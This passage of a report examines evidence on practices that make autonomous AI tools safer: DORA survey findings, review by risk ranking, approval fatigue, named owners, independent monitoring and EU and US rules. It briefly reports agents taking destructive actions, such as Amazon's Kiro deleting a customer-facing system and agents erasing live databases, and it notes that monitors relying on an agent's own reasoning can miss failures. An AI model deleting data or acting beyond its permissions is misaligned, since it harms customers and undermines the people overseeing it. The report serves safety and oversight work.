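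Under the rule, Amazon's Kiro outage has two process origins, the broad role and the missing second approval. A message showing that a manager had dropped the second approval to increase AI use would add a governance origin. Evidence that teams with the same usage target had kept the approval and avoided such outages would strengthen the case for the process level and weaken the case against the target. Amazon also called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*. Amazon could test that claim by giving engineers and agents the same task and role in a copy of the system, then comparing how often each deletes the environment.

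The rule favors organizations that keep few records, because an executive's undocumented choice will not pass the first step. Investigators should therefore record a level as "unknown" when the relevant messages and approvals are missing, and as "no origin found" only when they have read those records.

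## Which practices go with safer use of autonomous tools

In most of the 13 cases, a routine such as a narrower permission or a second approval could have stopped the failure, but that does not prove that the same routine makes other organizations safer. For a few practices, researchers have compared outcomes with and without them. For others, surveys show that organizations with the practice report better results, though those results may have other causes. The rest are untested recommendations made after incidents.

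In Wang and colleagues' replay of the Replit deletion, still the clearest comparison, agents erased records only when the tests used the live database. The larger studies of AI at work mostly measure speed, output or acceptance, so readers have to infer safety from them.

### AI use and failed software releases

DORA, a research program at Google Cloud, surveys software teams about how they work and how well their releases go. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is based on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025, 90% of whom used AI at work.

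The DORA survey measures delivery in two ways. *Throughput* is how quickly changes reach users, including how soon a team recovers from a failed release. *Instability*, the survey's closest measure of safety, is how often a release needs immediate repair and how often a team makes an unplanned release because of an incident.

People with higher AI adoption reported higher throughput and higher instability than otherwise similar people with lower adoption. A year earlier, DORA had estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability, so only the association with throughput reversed.

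DORA found no sign that instability did less damage among people who had adopted AI more heavily. Instability still went with worse products and more burnout. DORA checked this because a fast team might not mind failed releases if it can fix them within minutes.

The survey has three relevant weaknesses. DORA's score for AI adoption combines how much people rely on AI, how often they use it and how much they trust its output. Someone who is content at work may trust AI more and also rate the team more highly, which would link adoption scores to team ratings even if AI had no effect. People also misjudge how AI affects their work. In a METR experiment that DORA cites, AI tools slowed developers by 19%, but the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient. Finally, a team that gets better at finding its own faults will report more repairs, just as the hospital units where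 staff spoke openly about errors reported more of them.

DORA also looked for conditions that change what goes with AI adoption. It started with 15 candidates and kept the seven with substantial evidence.

| Capability | What DORA found where it was strong |
|---|---|
| A clear, well-known policy on AI | Larger gains in individual effectiveness and organizational performance, and less friction at work |
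| Good internal data | Larger gains in organizational performance |
| AI tools connected to internal data | Larger gains in individual effectiveness and code quality |
| Frequent use of version control | Larger gains in individual effectiveness (from saving changes often) and team performance (from undoing them often) |
| Small batches of work | Larger gains in product performance and less friction, but smaller gains in individual effectiveness |
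| A focus on users | Gains in team performance, compared with losses where the focus was weak |
| Good internal platforms (shared tools and services) | Larger gains in organizational performance, but more friction |

These findings do not cover instability. DORA says that frequently undoing changes does not directly reduce it, and good internal platforms were associated with slightly more of it. DORA attributes this to teams taking more risks when recovery is easy. (DORA later corrected "stability" to "instability" in that passage.) Taking more risks may be reasonable for a website, where a team can withdraw a bad page in minutes, but it is a poor trade for an agent that moves money or opens private files, because restoring the old software does not undo what the agent has already done.

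In its summary, DORA calls the seven capabilities "proven" to amplify AI's benefits. A note elsewhere more cautiously describes the results as comparisons between people, not established effects. DORA picked the seven because they stood out in this survey, so a second survey would be a fairer test. As of July 2026, DORA had not replaced the 2025 edition, and its latest report was a guide to calculating the return on AI.

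The main message of *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) is that AI "amplifies what's already there", so strong teams improve and struggling teams get worse. The performance results fit this fairly well, but the survey does not show that strong teams avoid the extra instability.

### Where the checking goes

Google's engineers suggest one reason for the failed releases. In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey analyzed 1,110 comments that Google software engineers wrote in the third quarter of 2025. In all ten activities studied, from writing code to learning, engineers reported both working faster and doing extra checking. An engineer can now produce a huge code change quickly, but a colleague is still expected to read every line. One engineer wrote that reviewing another person's code is "so much harder than writing it".

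Correcting AI output may also move up the hierarchy. Atlassian's 2026 survey of developers found that engineering leaders spend more time managing and correcting AI output than developers do, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. If leaders do correct more, some mistakes are getting past the people who use the tool and surfacing one level higher. But leaders may just notice the time more because correction is not their usual work.

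Activity logs don't rely on people's memory. CircleCI's *The new reality of software delivery* (2026) analyzed over 28 million automated runs that build and test code. Teams wrote far more code, but fewer changes reached production, and only a small group of top performers shipped faster and more reliably. This seems to conflict with the higher throughput in DORA's survey, but both could be right if heavy users of AI are concentrated among the top performers. CircleCI sells software for testing and releasing code, so it has a commercial interest in finding a bottleneck at that stage.

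Baolin and Harvey recommend giving authors automated feedback before a reviewer sees the code and keeping each change small. Both practices would save reviewers time, but Baolin and Harvey don't report how many faults either one prevents.

### Factories that adopted AI and dropped other routines

Evidence from American factories goes back further, to before generative AI. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyzed a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants and found that 22.8% used AI in 2021. Typical uses were cameras that inspect products and software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance.

 

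In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the same team found that plants scoring one standard deviation higher on AI use were 1.33% less productive, after allowing for differences in size, industry, equipment, management and other technology.

A second method gave a far larger loss of about 44%. It relied on whether plant managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier, and it assumed that such expertise affects productivity only through AI use. Plants that reported no such shortage used only about 8% more AI, so even a small direct link between expertise and productivity would greatly distort the result. McElheran and colleagues apply the 44% only to plants whose decision to use AI depended on expertise. They called the evidence causal in the abstract of an earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, but in the December 2025 version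 they say they did not aim to produce definitive causal estimates.

On average, early adopters that survived went on to grow faster. The initial losses were concentrated in older plants, where about half of the loss was associated with abandoning structured management practices, such as tracking performance indicators and investigating the causes of problems.

McElheran and colleagues describe a car plant where workers wrote the problems they met on whiteboards and managers used the notes to improve production. A plant that dropped the whiteboards when it installed an AI inspection system would lose a way to find failures, including those of the new system. The study measured productivity, not defects or injuries, so it does not show that this happened.

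Changes that improve safety can lower productivity. A plant that runs a backup line beside its new AI system produces less per dollar spent but can keep working when the system fails. AI use was also associated with larger stocks of unfinished goods, which cost money but give staff time to deal with a fault.

### Ownership and review at WhatsApp

*WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 months of AI-written code at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. The system of the same name began with privacy checks in 2023 and later repaired code and helped build features. Engineers accepted more than 3,000 of its changes.

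In 2024 the system tried to fix 11 types of automated warning about code. A dedicated team reviewed the fixes for one type of warning, about an unsafe programming library, and WhatsApp accepted 83% of them. Code owners scattered across the organization reviewed the fixes for another type, about Android apps, and WhatsApp accepted 31%. These owners more often ignored the proposed fixes, and the system eventually abandoned and resubmitted the ignored ones.

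The gap exaggerates the benefit of dedicated reviewers. Each resubmission counted as another proposal, which lowered the 31%. The two warnings also concerned different programming languages and different faults. And the 83% covers only fixes that no human had edited. The system produced 632 fixes for the unsafe library:

| Result | Fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 252 | 40% |
| Accepted after a person edited them | 312 | 49% |
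| Abandoned | 68 | 11% |

The reviewers edited work as well as approving it. Most of their edits were minor, such as changes to names and formatting, and the team used the edits to improve later fixes.

Acceptance rate is still a poor measure of safety, since a reviewer who approves everything has a rate of 100%. Mao and colleagues saw something close to this in reviewers who assumed they weren't liable for AI-written changes and approved them as if they had no effect, even when the changes were described as having one. Other reviewers assumed they would be liable for everything that followed, which gave them a reason to avoid complex changes. Mao and colleagues recommend making reviewers explicitly responsible for what they approve, with a way to escalate and undo risky changes.

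They also report similar bug rates in AI-written and human-written code, but give no figures. They all worked at Meta on the system they were evaluating.

### How much review can catch

Named reviewers have limited time, so sorting changes by risk before review can help them catch more of the dangerous ones. Suppose a company makes 300 changes a day, three of them dangerous. Its reviewers have time for 72, or 24%, and catch 80% of the dangerous changes they review. If they choose at random, they catch an average of 3 × 0.24 × 0.8, or about 0.6 dangerous changes a day. If the company first sorts changes by risk, so that 90% of the dangerous ones are among the 72, they catch 3 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 2.2.

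| Arrangement | Dangerous changes caught per day |
|---|---|
| Random review of 72 changes | 0.58 |
| The same, with reviewers who never miss a danger | 0.72 |
| Random review of 144 by twice as many reviewers | 1.15 |
| Random review of 144 by the same reviewers, who now catch 40% | 0.58 |
| Sorted review of 72, with 90% of the dangers included | 2.16 |
| Sorted review of 72, with 10% of the dangers included | 0.24 |

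In this example, sorting changes accurately by risk catches more dangerous changes than doubling the number of reviewers does. Having the same reviewers check twice as many changes gains nothing if the share of dangerous changes they catch falls by half. Bad sorting is worse than no sorting, and the reviewers would not notice because they never see the changes ranked as safe.

A company can check whether its risk ranking is reliable, with little extra work, by reviewing a small random sample of the lower-ranked changes. Suppose reviewers check the 60 top-ranked changes each day and 12 chosen at random from the other 240. If the top 60 contain 85% of the dangerous changes, the sample will reveal about two missed ones in 100 days. If they contain only 10%, it will reveal about 11.

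Organizations should sort tasks by what a change can affect, such as money, live data or access rights. WhatsApp uses four levels. The AI works alone on low-risk tasks and under supervision on medium-risk ones, shares decisions with people on high-risk ones, and only assists people with important modifications. Mao and colleagues do not report how often a dangerous task was assigned to a low level.

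### Approval fatigue and overreliance

Even with good sorting, 69 of the 72 changes on an average day are harmless, so reviewers get used to approving them. The problem is worse for someone who must confirm each step an agent takes. If an agent asks 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the person approves about 999 harmless requests over five days for each one they should refuse.

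Hospitals have long had this problem with drug safety alerts. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review of earlier studies by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of the alerts were unimportant, so overriding them was often right. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed 50 alerts can easily miss that the next one is important.

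People also defer to a machine's answer when they have the skill to see that it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were correct 82% and 46% of the time. Experience helped, but not enough to make the radiologists a reliable check on wrong suggestions.

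In Wang and colleagues' test, no model caused harm when a simulated user had to confirm its actions. But the test can't show whether real users would keep checking, because a simulated user does not get bored. The three developers who switched off their agents' confirmation prompts are a more realistic guide to what busy people do.

A company can reduce the number of approval requests by using access controls to block actions the agent never needs, and requiring approval only for actions that can't be undone. It can also test reviewers with a few requests that a careful person would reject but that would do no harm if approved. If reviewers approve most of them, the approval process provides little protection.

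### Six practices for agents

Investigators and companies have proposed many other practices after incidents. Six of them address most of the failures in the 13 cases, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Practice | Best evidence | Not yet measured |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced permissions | Experiments with and without access to live data | Whether it is safe to widen them after a good record |
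| A named owner | More fixes accepted from dedicated reviewers at WhatsApp | Whether owners notice failures sooner |
| Independent monitoring | Monitors detected most incidents at one cloud provider | How much harm the monitors prevented |
| Authority to stop | Individual cases | How often a stop prevents harm |
| Near-miss reporting | More reported errors in open hospital units | Whether reports about agents prevent later failures |
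| A risk review for each new model | One institute's account of its own mistake | Any effect on failures |

An enforced limit on an agent's permissions would have protected the data at PocketOS, but not the data at Meta, where an employee followed an agent's bad advice. Companies also want agents to do more over time, so they need a rule for widening access. A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because after 300 tasks without harm, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean tasks. The record also counts only for similar work, so repairing 3,000 test pages shows very little about how an agent would handle a customer database.

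**A named owner** is the person who must respond when a tool's behavior changes or a warning arrives. An owner might have questioned the outdated wiki page at Amazon, or asked whether the test environment at Irregular was really offline. The practice fails when the owner has no time, lacks the authority to change anything, or leaves without a successor. Naming several owners can make responsibility unclear again, as in the hospitals where more than one group was accountable for evaluating models.

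Monitoring should be run by people who don't gain from the agent's speed, and it should not depend on the agent's own account of its work. Anthropic's monitors of written reasoning do depend on that account. If two monitors each miss 20% of failures for unrelated reasons, only 4% of failures get past both, but a second monitor adds nothing if it misses the same failures as the first. Monitoring also fails when nobody is responsible for responding to alerts.

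Someone on duty needs the authority to stop the agent before the cause of a problem is clear. Toyota's factories let any worker signal a problem, and the line stops if nobody solves it in time. McElheran and colleagues note that such techniques spread widely in American manufacturing. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule applies a similar idea to severe alerts. People who expect to be blamed for a delay will not use this authority. A year without a stop may therefore mean that the agents behaved well or that people were afraid to stop them, and a practice drill would help to show which.

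**Near-miss reports** can reveal a hazard before it does damage, as when the developers' agents deleted tables that happened to be temporary. Such reports depend on staff who notice the problem and do not fear blame. Near misses by agents are easier to collect than those by nurses and pilots, because the system can automatically record every command that an access control refuses. These records will omit harmful actions that the agent was allowed to take.

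The last practice is to reconsider old risk decisions whenever the model changes. It would have caught the UK AI Security Institute's problem, which began as a reasonable decision about weaker models. The hazard analysis that Rismani and colleagues adapted for AI gives such a review a structure. For the retailer's refund agent, it would go as follows:

1. List the losses to avoid, such as customers losing money, and the conditions that could lead to them.
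2. Draw who or what controls the agent, and what information comes back to them.
3. Identify unsafe actions in context, such as paying a refund after the policy has changed but before anyone has updated the instructions.
4. Work out how each could happen, and what would prevent it.

With a new model, the reviewers would return mainly to the third and fourth steps, since a more capable agent may find actions that the old one could not take. The review fails if a supplier changes the model without telling its customers, or if new models arrive so often that staff copy the last review and change the date.

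### What regulators require of deployers

The EU's AI Act requires several of these practices, but only for high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets welfare. Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also report serious incidents, and if it has reason to believe the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

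These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for uses like these, so there is no evidence yet on whether they work. Most refund agents and coding agents would fall outside the high-risk category anyway. Robodebt probably would too, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people.

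In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to keep a list of their models, monitor them, and have people independent of the developers test them. The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the knowledge, incentives and standing to get a model changed. In April 2026 the regulators replaced it with more flexible guidance that does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

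No published study appears to compare model failures at banks that followed the 2011 guidance closely with those at banks that did not. Silicon Valley Bank changed the assumptions in its interest-rate model while that guidance was in force, which shows that a bank can have the rules and still lack anyone able to enforce them. This one case cannot show how many failures the guidance prevented at other banks.

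The delay in Europe gives researchers time to set up a better study. They could start recording now how long failures take to surface at deployers of high-risk systems and at similar organizations outside that category, then check whether the gap changes once the duties apply.
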